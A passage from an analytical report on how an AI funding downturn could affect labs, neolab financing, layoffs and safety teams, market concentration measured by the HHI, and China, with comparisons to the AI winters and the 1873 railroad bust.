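Forced sales could also bring on the downturn they are meant to soften. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion at the 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI has had trouble this autumn finding buyers for just $20 billion of new shares. A supplier that owns part of a lab also has an extra reason to give it more time to pay. Sharma would answer that this passes losses around instead of leaving them with whoever took the risk, and he's right that such rescues keep weak companies going. A ban on new cross-shareholdings would avoid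 the forced sales, but it would also cut off funding like the $26 billion that suppliers put into Anthropic in November alone.

A new antitrust case may not end before a bust. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in late 2025. A case that began now and took as long would end in 2031.

### Which labs might merge

Forecasters have said more about the kind of lab that will merge than about particular pairs. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (February 2026) predicts a wave of mergers and licence-and-hire deals among mid-sized AI companies that raised money during the excitement of 2024. Investors now favor either the few largest labs or specialists in fields such as law and health care, which leaves little money for those in between. S&P Global adds that labs are borrowing against their chips. If demand slows or prices drop, the payments will still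 be due, and some labs will have to raise money on bad terms or merge.

S&P Global followed 14 leading generative AI startups from early 2024 and found that nine had stalled, judging by their valuations. Of the ten with the most funding, three had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff to a buyer, or been greatly diminished. This happened during a boom, so a downturn would presumably be harder on companies like them.

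S&P Global was less accurate about the largest labs. It cited a projected valuation of $300 billion for Anthropic's stock market listing, and nine months later Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. Forecasts about particular labs could prove wrong just as quickly.

Reflection fits S&P Global's description of a likely seller better than most labs. It has released one model, it was seeking a very high valuation, and it has already discussed a sale with one of its investors. Mistral, the French lab, looks safer for now because it raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Cohere would be between the two because it has found a partner and a backer but still has to raise the rest of the money it needs.

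## How labs leave the market, and what happens to their staff

A lab that runs short of money and can't find a buyer can stay open if it stops training frontier models and sells something that costs less to make, as several labs already have. In a downturn, the first to leave the market would probably be young labs with little revenue that last raised money a year or two earlier. Their best researchers would find other jobs easily, as long as the largest companies kept hiring.

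### Degrees of exit

| What happens | What the lab can still sell | Case |
|---|---|---|
| It stops pretraining but keeps using its old models | Updates and products based on those models | Adept, 2024 |
| It builds on another lab's open-weight model | A version adapted for its own customers | 01.AI, 2025 |
| It turns to applications | Software that helps customers use AI | Aleph Alpha, since 2024 |
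| Its parent closes it | Nothing | Uber AI Labs, 2020 |
| It goes bankrupt | Whatever a buyer keeps running | Character.AI, 2026 |

Adept, a US lab that trained models to operate software, had raised about $415 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team, and Adept kept selling products based on its existing models. Adept said its original plan would have diverted a lot of attention from products to raising money for new models. It therefore left the market partly because of funding, even though AI funding was growing fast that year.

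01.AI is a Beijing company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In early 2025 it stopped pretraining very large models, and much of its pretraining team moved to Alibaba. It then began selling business software that runs on DeepSeek's open-weight models.

From outside, these exits can look like a pause. OpenAI paused for over a year between base models but kept the people and chips to pretrain again, whereas 01.AI gave up its team. A lab that gives up its team would have to rebuild it before coming back, probably at a time when investors doubted the lab.

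There is no clear case of a parent company closing a frontier lab. The nearest example is Uber AI Labs, which did research for a ride-hailing company and never sold general-purpose models. Uber closed the lab in May 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for rides and the company was cutting 3,000 jobs.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, went through most of these stages. It trained its own models until August 2024, when Google licensed its technology and hired its founders. The company then said it would rely more on other developers' models. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. It hopes to find a buyer and will wind down the platform if it gets no suitable bid, according to its announcement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

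Character.AI told the court that its costs were high and that it couldn't generate enough cash "to support its business in the present form" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). It also blamed possible legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators. Families had sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). A shortage of funding was only part of the trouble. The company had stopped competing at the frontier two years before it went bankrupt, so anyone who tracks exits by counting bankruptcies will notice them late.

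### What decides who leaves first

A lab's runway, the time until its cash runs out, limits how long it can stay in the market. A lab whose revenue covers most of its costs can extend its runway with modest cuts, unless contracts commit it to payments it can't reduce. A parent company with other profits, or a government that wants a lab of its own, can fund the lab indefinitely.

| | Independent leader: OpenAI | Hyperscaler's lab: Amazon's | National lab: Mistral | Neolab: Discovery Loop |
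|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Nearly 3 years at this year's rate | As long as Amazon pays | Raised €3 billion in September | Raised $1.2 billion in December |
| Costs covered by revenue | 39% in 2025 | Hard to separate from Amazon's | Some | Probably none |
| Contracted payments | Very large | Amazon's responsibility | Much smaller than OpenAI's | Probably small |
| Parent with other profits | No | Yes | No | No |
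| State backing | No direct funding | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI is unlikely to leave the market soon. It has a lot of cash, and it would have little to sell if it stopped improving its models. The main danger is that its contractual commitments grow even if its revenue doesn't. Anthropic is safer for now, because its revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs in the first half of 2026, even before its share sale.

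A hyperscaler can afford to keep its AI lab running but can decide that it no longer needs it. In July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in the team behind its best models while pursuing a $200 billion AI build-out (International Business Times UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026)). Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells other labs' models through its cloud, so it could manage without its own models. Google would find that much harder, because it uses Gemini throughout its search engine and other products.

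Mistral has help from the French government. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Cohere, says governments increasingly treat ownership of frontier models as a matter of national security. That gives them a reason to keep paying when ordinary investors stop. But Mistral's €3 billion would pay for less than a month of OpenAI's compute this year. A government could easily keep Mistral in business while the lab fell far behind the frontier. Mistral would then probably turn to applications or to running other labs' open-weight models for French customers.

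A neolab is a young, research-led AI company that raises large sums before it has much revenue. Discovery Loop, founded by the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, has hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. If it spent $400 million a year, mostly on compute, the $1.2 billion it has raised would last until late 2029. A neolab that had raised the same amount in early 2025 and spent it at the same rate would run out in early 2028. In a long downturn, a neolab's survival could depend more on when it last raised money than on how good its research is.

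### How neolabs raise money

The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Most had no revenue, and only 16 disclosed any, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Leonis report. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* gives lower figures of more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. The two firms evidently define neolabs differently. Leonis includes Mistral as well as makers of robots and drug-discovery models.

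Leonis sorts these labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how quickly a success would bring in revenue. It names each type after the investors who suit it best.

| Type | Cost of testing the idea | Time to revenue | Labs | Share of the money | Average per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | High | Long | 60 | 60% | $940 million |
| Strategic | High | Short | 24 | 30% | $1.2 billion |
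| Venture | Low | Short | 26 | 8% | $290 million |
| Grant | Low | Long | 9 | 2% | $210 million |

Most of the money has gone to labs that need much more and won't have revenue for years. Leonis gives the example of a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion that must spend another $15 billion before it has a product. If the lab is eventually worth $100 billion, today's investors make about 2.5 times their money, because later funding rounds shrink their share. For them to make ten times their money, the lab would have to be worth nearly $400 billion. Investors in a $1 billion lab that needs only $300 million more would make about 87 times their money if it reached the same $100 billion. When money is scarce, venture investors have good reason to stop funding the more expensive lab first, even if its research is going well.

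Investors also have little evidence to judge these labs by. A biotech company without revenue has to pass clinical trials in a fixed order, and its value changes with the results. Neolabs have no equivalent, so investors look at who works there, how much compute the lab has secured, and how keen other investors are. Mistral, with about $400 million of annualized revenue, and the robotics company Skild, with $30 million of revenue, were both valued at $14 billion in Leonis's data. (Mistral's valuation has since risen.)

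A high valuation also helps a lab recruit, because it makes the lab's shares worth enough to compete with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that larger companies pay to keep senior researchers. If the valuation falls, employees' shares lose value and some employees leave. The team is most of what investors paid for, so each departure makes the next funding round harder and gives the remaining staff another reason to leave.

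Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, may have had a mild version of this problem. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product. In late 2025 it tried to raise more at a $50 billion valuation but failed. Two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, but they may have had other reasons to leave, and the company kept operating.

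Leonis thinks a good team limits investors' losses, because a large company will usually want to hire it. The deals made by Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all support this, but they date from 2024, when large companies were competing for researchers. If those companies were cutting costs too, investors would recover a lot less.

Many neolabs also share Nvidia as an investor. It owned part of 34 of the 119, more than any venture capital firm did, and the newsletter writer Dominguez (2026) puts the number it backs at 48 in *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation*. Nvidia has plenty of cash despite its troubles this autumn, but if it stopped investing, dozens of labs would have to find another investor at the same time.

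Leonis expects venture funds, large companies and governments to move towards the labs that suit each of them, and doesn't expect neolabs to collapse together. That seems plausible in a slowdown. In a contraction, though, the sovereign labs would need governments or very rich individuals to take over much of a $57 billion category, and few governments have shown interest in funding foreign startups.

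### Chinese world-model startups

Chinese investors have already begun to pull out of neolabs that build world models, which are AI systems that learn how an environment changes so that they can predict what an action will do. World models were the most fashionable subject at China's main AI conference in July 2026. By November, leading funds were willing to back only a handful of world-model companies, according to *资本正在撤离“世界模型”* (衡宇, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Investors made only five deals in world models and related physical AI in October, clearly fewer than before.

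Investors had spent too much too early, and one leading fund had used up its whole 2026 AI budget by the middle of the year. They had also seen dozens of demonstrations with the same flaws, though they hadn't concluded that the technology would fail. Then the robot maker Unitree listed its shares in August, and by mid-October they had fallen 63% from their first-day peak. Unitree had real products, so its fall made investors question what labs without any were worth.

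The few founders who could still raise money easily were mostly young researchers with excellent records from Tsinghua, Peking University or MIT. This roughly fits Leonis's account, since reputation is one of the few things investors can check. One company backed by the financial group Ant could also still raise money easily.

Funding news hid the change for a while, because Chinese startups commonly wait about three months to announce a deal. In the autumn, startups were still announcing money that investors had committed in the spring.

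The withdrawal was narrow. In November DeepSeek closed a round of about $15 billion, the largest for a Chinese AI company, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among its investors (Nexithon Technologies, *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens*, 2026). DeepSeek still had to limit long conversations because it couldn't get enough chips. Outside China, a world-model startup called Emulate was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, 2026).

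Well-known world-model labs were also finding buyers. In September AMD offered $8.2 billion for World Labs, which the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li founded, and in October Amazon was reportedly discussing buying Decart for about $7 billion. Some people in the field took the AMD offer as a bad sign, because a lab with one of the most famous founders in AI had chosen to sell to a chip company. For World Labs' investors, though, $8.2 billion was a good price for a company little more than two years old.

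### The two AI winters

Historians usually date the two AI winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. These are the field's only long funding downturns, so they are worth comparing with the present, though the funding involved was tiny by today's standards.

Before the AI winter of 1974, most American money for AI came from one defence agency, DARPA. Congress had begun to insist that military research serve a military purpose, and DARPA replaced open-ended grants with specific projects. It also ended a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University, worth about $3 million a year, because it was disappointed with the results. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to stop funding AI research at all but a few universities.

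Research that had other funding survived. The US National Institutes of Health supported Stanford researchers who built programs that gave medical advice, and researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed the programming language Prolog. Both contributed to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists and brought investors back.

The second AI winter bankrupted companies as well as ending grants. AI researchers wrote most of their programs in the language Lisp, and several firms sold expensive computers designed to run it. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun ran Lisp well enough and cost much less, and the market for Lisp computers, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year. Symbolics, its larger rival, shrank for several years and filed for bankruptcy in 1993. DARPA also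 cut its AI spending sharply from 1987. In his history *The Brain Makers*, H. P. Newquist counts more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

The exposure test above would have predicted this fairly well. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. each had one main product and no parent company. Xerox and Texas Instruments also made Lisp machines, but they had other businesses and dropped the product. Research on neural networks, which led to today's models, survived partly at Bell Labs, where AT&T's telephone profits paid for Yann LeCun's work on reading handwritten digits. Public money in Canada supported Geoffrey Hinton.

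The Lisp machine makers lost their customers to a cheaper product, and more funding would only have delayed their failure. The closest modern equivalent is a mid-sized lab whose paid models are no better than open-weight ones anyone can download. Such a lab would be in trouble even if funding were plentiful.

Neural network research was also cheap in 1990, when a professor with a salary and a workstation could make real progress. After a crash today, university researchers could still invent better algorithms, but they couldn't test them in a frontier pretraining run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Large-scale training would continue only at companies or in government projects that could still pay for it.

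### Layoffs in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have cut many jobs during the boom, so layoffs alone don't show that money is short.

| Where | When | Jobs cut | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's data annotation team | September 2025 | About 500 | Switch to specialist annotators |
| Meta's AI lab | October 2025 | About 600 | Faster decisions |
| Meta as a whole | By June 2026 | 8,000 | Reorganization around AI |
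| Oracle as a whole | By June 2026 | 21,000 | AI doing more of the work |

A company's other spending is the best indication of whether it cut jobs because it was short of money. A company short of cash also tends to freeze hiring and order fewer chips. A company that is reorganizing hires people for other work. If AI has replaced the staff, the company should be able to do the same work without them.

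Meta's cuts in October 2025 were a reorganization. They hit its long-standing research group, FAIR, along with product and infrastructure teams, but spared a new team of researchers it had just hired at great expense. Meta was also increasing its capital spending. After the company-wide cuts in 2026, Mark Zuckerberg admitted mistakes in the AI overhaul but still planned to invest more in AI (International Business Times UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026)).

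Puri (2026) reports in *Meta Was Hours Away From Another Massive AI Layoff Wave* that Zuckerberg cancelled another large round of layoffs in August because AI had raised productivity less than he had hoped. This is good evidence that Meta had been counting on automation, since a company that needed the cash would probably have gone ahead with the layoffs.

Oracle's reasons for cutting jobs are harder to judge. It spent $1.84 billion on restructuring, or about $88,000 for each job cut, and warned of more cuts as AI changes which workers the company needs (Puri (2026), in *Oracle Signals More AI-Led Layoffs After 21,000 Job Cuts*). But Oracle was also borrowing heavily to build data centers. In January, analysts at the bank TD Cowen had said Oracle was considering 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts, which would free $8–10 billion of cash flow. AI may have made the cuts easier, but Oracle also needed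 cash for its data centers.

Executives have a reason to blame job cuts on automation, because it makes a company sound efficient rather than overstretched. *AI Layoffs Reach Record Pace* (Puri, 2026) reports that technology companies attributed 40% of their job cuts to automation, but that restructuring had become a leading cause of US layoffs generally.

The first people to lose their jobs were often data annotators, whose work is easiest to replace, and researchers whose projects were furthest from a product. In 2023, Meta had similarly cut a team of about a dozen scientists who used AI to predict the shapes of proteins. A lab that really was short of money would probably start with the same groups. It might then cut sales and support staff, and keep the people who run its main models until last.

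### Where researchers go

Researchers who lose their jobs have usually been able to start companies. Former members of Meta's protein team founded EvolutionaryScale, which continued their work and raised $142 million in 2024. Leonis studied 284 neolab founders and found that many of the American founders came from Google, OpenAI and Meta. European founders came largely from Google DeepMind, and Chinese founders more often came from universities.

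According to Leonis, many of these founders left because they believed in an idea more strongly than their employer did and couldn't get enough compute to test it. In a downturn, labs would ration compute and frustrate more researchers, who would have fewer investors to turn to. More researchers would have to stay where they were or join a richer lab.

Leonis estimates that probably only a few thousand people in the world can credibly lead a training run near the frontier. Those people would get job offers even in a bad year. Other staff would find it much harder to get work, particularly if several labs laid people off at once. Some would go to universities or to companies outside AI that can't match the labs' pay today.

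### Whether safety teams are more exposed

Safety teams have lost staff and influence several times, but mostly while money was plentiful. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. It moved many of these people to other work, so the changes reflect the company's priorities more than its finances.

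Microsoft provides a better example of a cut made to save money. In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, it dismissed the rest of its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. It kept other teams that worked on responsible AI.

These cases suggest that long-term safety research is more exposed to cuts than testing. A lab short of cash could postpone work on future systems without losing revenue this year, but it needs people to check each model before release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results, and a lab that dismissed its testers would risk releasing such a model by mistake. The lawsuits against Character.AI show that failing to protect users can be expensive.

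Safety researchers outside the large labs would lose relatively little if venture capitalists invested less, because they depend on other funding. Leonis places safety research among its grant-type neolabs, which have raised only 2% of the total. These researchers would be hurt more if their donors had made their fortunes in AI shares, because those donors would have less to give just as the labs were cutting their own research.

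## Whether a downturn would concentrate the market

When a small lab closes or sells itself, the remaining labs divide up its customers. A downturn would therefore probably concentrate the markets for frontier models and cloud computing. The market for cheaper models could become less concentrated, because anyone with enough chips can offer an open-weight model that someone else has trained.

### How to measure concentration

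Market concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold. US regulators usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. The index is close to zero in a market with many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024).

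Suppose five labs share a market.

| What happens | Shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| The largest lab buys the smallest | 40, 25, 20, 15 | 2,850 |
| The smallest closes, and the others gain in proportion to their size | 33, 28, 22, 17 | 2,654 |
| Ten entrants with 1% each replace the smallest | 30, 25, 20, 15, ten with 1 | 2,160 |
| Ten entrants take their 10% from the largest instead | 20, 25, 20, 15, 10, ten with 1 | 1,760 |

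The closure raises the index about two thirds as much as the merger does, so a market can become much more concentrated without any deal for regulators to review. Ten entrants make little difference to concentration if they only replace a failed lab, but far more if they win customers from the leader.

US regulators treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and either the market is above 1,800 or the merged firm would have over 30% of it. The companies can try to prove otherwise. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so the one in the table adds 2 × 30 × 10 = 600 points and would be presumed illegal under both tests. In February 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson kept these thresholds in force until the agencies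 adopt new ones.

Any market with five firms or fewer is highly concentrated by this standard, since even five firms of equal size score 2,000. If only four or five companies can afford to train frontier models, the market for those models will be highly concentrated whatever happens to funding.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

The AI business has several layers, and concentration varies a lot between them.

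| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power shipped, late 2025 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | About 4,800 |
| Cloud | Business spending, late 2025 | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,400–1,600 |
| Models | Business use, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% | 2,100–2,300 |
| Models | Business spending | OpenAI 56% | At least 3,100 |
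| Models used for coding | Business use, 2025 | Anthropic 54%, OpenAI 21%, Google 11% | 3,500–3,700 |

The chip figures come from Voronoi's *Ranked* and the cloud figures from TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The cloud range assumes that no other provider has more than 5%.

The two business surveys differ on which lab led. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first, while a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI more than half of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so neither is neutral. They also measured different things, since a business can use one lab's models more and still pay another lab more. Both surveys are out of date because Anthropic's revenue has since overtaken OpenAI's. OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, so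 a lab can lose its lead in this market quickly.

Applications are harder to measure because businesses use several at once. According to data cited by a16z, about 85% of companies use OpenAI's models or applications and nearly 55% use Anthropic's, so roughly 40% or more use both. The coding shares in 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*, which come from a Menlo report, are the best indication of how concentrated a single use can be.

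Cloud computing became more concentrated during the boom. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61% of the market in late 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts their share at 67%. That is a large increase for less than a year, and part of it may come from a change in what Synergy counts. Ownership of AI chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

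A downturn would probably concentrate cloud computing further, because the neoclouds have more debt and fewer other businesses than the largest cloud providers. The HHI for the whole cloud market might barely rise, though. CoreWeave's revenue of just over $1.5 billion a quarter was about 1.3% of that market in late 2025, so if Amazon had bought CoreWeave then, the HHI would have risen by only about 70 points. A regulator that wanted to stop such a deal would have to argue that renting out AI chips is a separate market, in which CoreWeave has a much larger share.

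The chip market could become less concentrated. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and if they had to cut spending, they might cut their orders from Nvidia first. But a concentration index for chips alone would not measure the advantage of working at several layers. Google is among the top three in every row of the table that lists three companies, so it could lose money on models for years and still earn it back on cloud computing or chips.

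### Wheeler's argument

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks a crash would help the companies that are already dominant. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Wheeler warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let them absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Together with his other recent work, the argument goes roughly like this:

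1. A few companies already control the computing power, data and distribution that AI depends on.
2. In a bust, their rivals would run out of money before they did.
3. The dominant companies would then absorb those rivals.
4. Antitrust cases brought afterwards would be too slow to reverse this.

There is strong evidence that a few companies already control computing power. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of US cloud capacity (Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025)), which is close to Synergy's worldwide figures. In an earlier article that PYMNTS summarizes, he wrote that these companies use openness to grow and then close their systems to protect their position. Their control over models is less clear, because no cloud company owns either of the two labs with the most revenue.

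Mihir Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the labs' independence is mostly an illusion, since OpenAI relies on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon. That was more accurate a year or two ago. Both labs now rent computing power from several suppliers, and Anthropic has raised enough money from the public to bargain with all of them.

Large cloud companies' rivals would probably run out of money before they did. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that large cloud companies can absorb short-term losses and earn money by selling computing to AI developers, whichever developer succeeds. But they are less able to absorb losses now that the industry relies more on complex financing, as Sarah Myers West (2026) warned a US Senate committee in June. Oracle could even be among the companies that need rescuing.

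The weakest step in the argument is the claim that dominant companies would absorb their rivals. They could easily buy small labs, but OpenAI and Anthropic cost too much for almost any buyer. Concentration could still rise if labs closed and their customers moved to the leaders, as in the third row of the first table. In that case, Anthropic and Google might be the winners, and Wheeler's proposed remedy would have to cover more than mergers.

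Wheeler's argument about timing is stronger. In *Too little, too late* (2026), Baer and Wheeler argue that antitrust enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets, and the FTC's five-year case against Meta supports this claim. But a preventive rule that stopped large companies from buying struggling labs would also remove one of the main reasons investors fund such labs.

### Railroads after 1873

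The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Bonds paid for more than three quarters of the construction, and by late 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends (Ahamed 2026, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*). The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second line across the continent. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million, so he began lending the railroad his depositors' money. His bank failed that September. Within two years a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

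By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage, according to Kshirsagar. This fits Wheeler's warning, but the crash of 1873 was only part of the cause. The historian Richard White, in an interview with Derek Thompson, describes further crashes in the early 1880s and the 1890s. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners estimates that about a quarter of all railroads went bankrupt in each of the busts of 1873 and 1893. J.P. Morgan's syndicate formed the Southern Railway from bankrupt lines in 1894, more than twenty years after Cooke's failure.

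Railroad track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, so a patient buyer could collect bankrupt lines over decades. A buyer of AI chips would have to put them to work within a few years. After a bust, the AI industry could therefore consolidate much faster than the railroads did, or its assets could lose their value before anyone had collected them.

The railroads' new owners were also mostly financiers, and something similar could happen to data centers. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply in a crash. With no AI models of their own to protect, they would have good reason to rent to any lab that could pay.

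The HHI would have understated the railroads' power. Seven equal groups with two-thirds of the mileage score only about 640, and small companies with the remaining third would add little, so the national market would not count as even moderately concentrated today. But a farmer with only one line nearby had no choice of railroad. In AI, too, a company may have several suppliers for simple tasks and only one or two for the hardest ones.

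Farmers still kept much of what they gained from the railroads. Kshirsagar says this was because railroads charged by weight and distance, couldn't tell which farms were most profitable, and rarely farmed themselves. But AI providers can observe how customers use their models, and they sell products that compete with their customers' own. They also charge by use, and no regulator limits the price. The same level of concentration could therefore do more harm in AI than it did in rail. For now, competition limits the danger, because a business that already uses two labs can move work from one to the other.

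Electricity and telecom also became concentrated after their busts. Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, and regional monopolies took over much of the industry. After the telecom crash, Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom, and a handful of carriers soon owned most of the broadband network. These cases support Wheeler, but all three industries relied on physical networks that are wasteful to build twice, while an open-weight model can be copied for almost nothing.

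### What could help new competitors

Cheap chips, free models and available researchers could help new companies enter the market after a bust. Kshirsagar doubts that the chips would matter. He expects them to last one to three years and says a data center full of two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless" in a 2027 bust. That seems too pessimistic. If new chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year, a two-year-old chip is a better buy than a new one if it sells for less than about 60% of its original price, ignoring electricity costs. An entrant could do useful work with such chips, though probably not train a frontier model.

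Open-weight models do more to counter concentration, because a new company can start with a model only months behind the leaders' and spend its money on adapting it. They also limit what the leading labs can charge for ordinary work. So far they have taken little of the market. 42neurons reports that open models had 12% of business use, mostly of Meta's models, and that Chinese open models had only about 1%.

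A lab that gives its models away earns little from them directly, so in a downturn it might stop paying to train new ones. Its existing models would then gradually fall behind, though more slowly if frontier labs were also short of money.

Laid-off researchers would struggle to raise money for ambitious new labs, so the most likely entrants are small companies that build on open-weight models and sell to customers who don't need the best model.

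### Whether cheaper models would catch up

How many customers need the best model depends on what they value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier lab whose spending grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the fixed-budget developer's models keep improving, but more slowly.

Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. They call these "meek" metrics. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. Otherwise the frontier lab keeps a lead, and the metric is "mighty". (This result assumes that the measure behaves fairly regularly as compute grows.)

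Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose both developers start with a model that gets each step of a task right 80% of the time. Improvements in chips and algorithms quadruple each developer's effective compute every year, and the frontier lab also triples its spending. Halving the error rate requires about 90 times as much compute, according to earlier research cited by Fogelson and colleagues. The longest task in the table is the number of steps a model can complete half the time, if a single error ruins the task.

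| Year | Steps right, cheap model | Steps right, frontier model | Longest task, cheap model | Longest task, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| 3 | 89.5% | 93.7% | 6 steps | 11 steps |
| 10 | 97.6% | 99.6% | 29 steps | 159 steps |

The gap in accuracy between the frontier model and the cheap one widens to about 4 percentage points and then shrinks to 2. Over the same ten years, the frontier model starts with no lead in task length and ends up completing tasks more than five times as long. A programmer who checks the work after every few steps would eventually be happy with the cheap model, but one who wants to hand over a whole project would keep paying for the frontier model.

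A downturn changes the result if it stops the frontier lab from increasing its spending. Suppose this happens after year 3. The lab still has 27 times the cheap developer's compute, but that ratio stops growing. In year 10 the longest task for the lab's model is 48 steps, less than twice the cheap model's, instead of 159. Fogelson and colleagues also note that the compute gap may shrink if revenue doesn't grow fast enough to justify more spending.

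This is the best reason to think that a downturn could make the market less concentrated, but it assumes that the cheap developer keeps its budget and learns about every improvement in algorithms. In a downturn, small developers might lose their funding altogether, and frontier labs could keep their best methods secret. Some customers also want only the best model, and most of them would still choose frontier models even if cheap models had almost caught up.

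### China

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes how a US bust could help China. In its scenario, American labs short of money raise prices, lay off staff and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies then offer cheaper open models to developing countries, much as they did with mobile phones and solar power. Once a country has built Chinese AI into its infrastructure, switching becomes expensive, and Chinese systems become standard across much of the world.

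One premise of Chatham House's scenario was that language models were reaching a plateau, but they have improved quickly since. The scenario could still happen, because labs could run short of money even while their models were improving. Its claim that labs would raise prices is less certain, because a lab that needed cash and had spare chips might lower prices to win customers. That would leave less room for Chinese competitors.

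Chinese labs would be only partly protected from a shortage of money. Chatham House says China draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, but calls the country "not watertight from shocks". This autumn, DeepSeek raised about $15 billion, with money from large companies that profit from other businesses, while Chinese investors abandoned most world-model startups. A worldwide recession would probably hurt the smaller Chinese labs too, and China's own market could become more concentrated.

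A shortage of chips may limit China more than a shortage of money. Huawei shipped only about 3% of the computing power in Voronoi's figures, and Nvidia shipped 65.5%. After a US bust, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to seek permission to sell more of them to China. Chatham House thinks Washington might instead tighten export controls to protect the US lead. Fogelson and colleagues expect such controls to delay a rival, rather than hold it back permanently, on tasks that don't need the best model.

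If American labs cut their research, Chinese labs would have less to copy, but they could still gain customers abroad with the models they already have. The world market for AI models could then become less concentrated while the American market became more concentrated.

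## Indicators that would show which path is under way

The clearest early sign of a funding downturn would be several hyperscalers cutting their capital spending plans at the same time. Other indicators are noisier, and some gave false warnings in 2025. In early December 2026, the indicators best fit a slowdown, with serious trouble among the neoclouds, but several indicators conflict.

### What makes a good indicator

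A good indicator changes early enough for people to act on it. Bankruptcies usually come too late, as Character.AI's did. A good indicator also measures money or compute rather than sentiment, so a cancelled contract is better evidence than a gloomy survey. Finally, it should differ from one path to another. Layoffs don't distinguish the paths well, because AI companies have cut thousands of jobs even during the boom.

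The value of a reading depends on how much more likely it is on one path than on the others:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading on this path ÷ chance of it otherwise)

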